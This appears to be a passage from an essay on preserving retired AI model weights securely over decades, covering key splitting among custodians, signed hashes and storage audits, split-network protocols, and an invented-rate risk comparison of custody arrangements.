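Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

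Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda's inference that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. People use these curves to exchange keys and sign documents. An archive would normally encrypt the weights file with a different kind of cipher, such as AES, which Valsorda's summary doesn't mention. The immediate danger would be to the key shares. Anyone who recorded them travelling over the internet under a weak method might later recover enough of them to rebuild the key, so holders should collect their shares in person.

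*Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026) shows how quickly a design can become outdated, since it came out only a month before the announcement. In its design, participants generate elliptic-curve keys and publish encrypted models to distributed storage, where others can find them. The NSA warned in its advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An archive should therefore guard its encrypted file as well as the key, and could encrypt the file twice with unrelated ciphers so that a thief would have to break both.

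Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm. An archive would therefore need to budget for re-encryption about every ten years.

### Proving that the file is unchanged

The developer can sign a record containing the model's public name, its settings and the hash of its weights. Anyone can then verify the signature with the developer's public key, without seeing the weights. Digital signatures become less secure over time, as ciphers do, so the developer or the archive would have to sign the record again with a newer method before the old one failed. Libraries in several countries could also keep printed copies of the hash.

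A criminal buying stolen weights could use a plain hash of the weights to confirm that they were genuine. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it, and sealing that number with the key. The archive can safely publish a separate hash of the encrypted file.

Publishing the hash doesn't prove that the archive still has the file, since an archive that had lost it could keep publishing the same hash. Before the handover, the developer could pick 100 random numbers and compute the hash of each number followed by the whole encrypted file. An independent auditor would keep the numbers and hashes secret. Twice a year for 50 years, the auditor would send the archive a new number from the list and check the hash it returned. Only someone with the complete file could compute the right hash, and the auditor would never need a copy of the file.

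In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) recommend hashing and signing weights and logging every transfer when a model may become evidence. They note that even a perfectly preserved model may not repeat its earlier behaviour, which can depend on random choices, settings and the documents it retrieved at the time. They propose a timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact version and conditions that produced it. An archive can't create that record afterwards, so the developer would have to make it while the model was still in service.

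### Once somebody runs the model

These measures protect the weights only while the file is encrypted. Whoever controls the machine that runs the model may be able to copy the decrypted weights and use the copy without a key. Each key holder should publish the date and purpose of every decryption, so that the archive can't hide one without the help of two holders. Those logs wouldn't record what someone did with a copy afterwards.

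Researchers have proposed ways to avoid keeping a complete, usable copy of a model in one place. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs only part of the network and passes its intermediate results to the next. The parts also change over time, coordinated so that the model's answers stay the same but parts stolen at different times don't fit together. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) treats a small set of influential weights as a key, so that the remaining weights, if leaked, would form a much less useful model.

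Three institutions could use the split-network method to run an old model without any one of them holding all of it. Each would need suitable chips and fast connections, and they could still reassemble the model by pooling their parts. Neither method has a long enough track record for an archive to rely on it alone.

### An illustrative calculation

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose each custodian has a 1% chance each year of losing its copy of the weights and a 0.5% chance of misusing it or letting someone else do so, and that these events are independent. Over 50 years, the chance that a single copy survives is s = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, and the chance that somebody misuses it is m = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

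Giving full copies to three custodians makes the model much more likely to survive, because it would be lost only if all three lost their copies. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − (1 − s)³, or 94%, where s is the chance that a given custodian's copy survives. But any of the three can misuse the model, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − m)³, or 53%, where m is the chance that a given custodian misuses it.

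With a two-of-three key, the model survives if at least two shares survive, which has probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), or 66%. Misuse requires at least two holders to fail, which has probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m), or 13%. If all three holders had to agree, as in the cryptographers' election, misuse would fall to 1% but survival would fall to 22%. A three-of-five key does better than two-of-three, with 69% survival and 8% misuse.

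Real failures are often correlated. One war could destroy several copies, and one law could compel several holders. If half of each yearly risk comes from events that affect all three custodians at once, the chance of no shared disaster is 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.778. For the remaining, separate risks, the formula above with s = 0.995⁵⁰ gives 0.874. The chance that a two-of-three deposit survives is therefore 0.778 × 0.874, or 68%. The other figures in the middle column are calculated the same way.

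| Arrangement | Independent failures: survival / misuse | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 61% / 22% | 61% / 22% | 61% / 22% |
| Three full copies | 94% / 53% | 77% / 39% | 61% / 22% |
| Two-of-three key | 66% / 13% | 68% / 15% | 61% / 22% |

Three custodians are no better than one if every failure affects all three at once, so the choice of custodians matters more than their number.

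The example also assumes that nobody replaces a lost share. If the holders checked their shares every year and replaced any lost ones, the model would be lost only if two holders failed in the same year, and survival over 50 years would rise from 66% to about 98.5%. Yearly checks would also protect three full copies against loss, but they couldn't retrieve a copy that somebody had already taken.

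### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings below are judgements based on the law and the precedents. "Alone" means that the archive or the institute holds both the file and the key. "Several states" means that public bodies in different countries each hold a share of the key.

| Arrangement | Survival | Safety from theft | Safety from disclosure | Safety from state use | Research access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
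| Deletion | None | Complete, except for copies already stolen | Complete | Complete, with the same exception | None |
| Developer alone | Fair, until a sale or bankruptcy | Fair to good | Good | Fair, since it can refuse and sue | At the company's discretion |
| Archive alone | Good | Fair | Fair, depending on title | Poor | Poor without outside engineers |
| Institute alone | Poor | Fair | Fair, depending on title | Poor | Good for approved testers |
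| Archive with outside key holders | Good, if they replace lost shares | Good | Good | Good, unless a government can compel enough holders | Slow |
| Several states | Good, while they cooperate | Good | Good | Very good against one state, weaker against allies | Very slow |

Deletion is the right baseline because it removes every risk that custody creates. If the model's survival is worth V and its misuse would do harm H, then at the invented rates a two-of-three deposit is better than deletion when 0.66V is greater than 0.13H, or when H is less than about five times V. The limit is about 2.7 times V for a single copy and only about 1.8 times V for three full copies. The harm from misusing an ordinary old chatbot would probably fall within all three limits, but the harm from misusing a model that could help someone cause an epidemic would exceed them all.

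Moving a model from the developer to an archive that holds the key mostly replaces the risk that the developer goes bankrupt with the risk that the state uses the model. Having outsiders hold the key reduces the risk of state use without making the file much less likely to survive, and it adds little inconvenience if people seldom open the file. It works poorly for an institute that tests a model every week, because the institute would need either constant approvals or its own permanent copy of the key.

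Splitting an encryption key among several states would best prevent misuse by any one of them, provided they were not close allies. This would require an international agreement, and no governments have yet made one for model weights. States that distrust each other enough to prevent misuse might also refuse legitimate requests. A researcher who wanted to test an old model for deception could wait years for two foreign ministries to agree.
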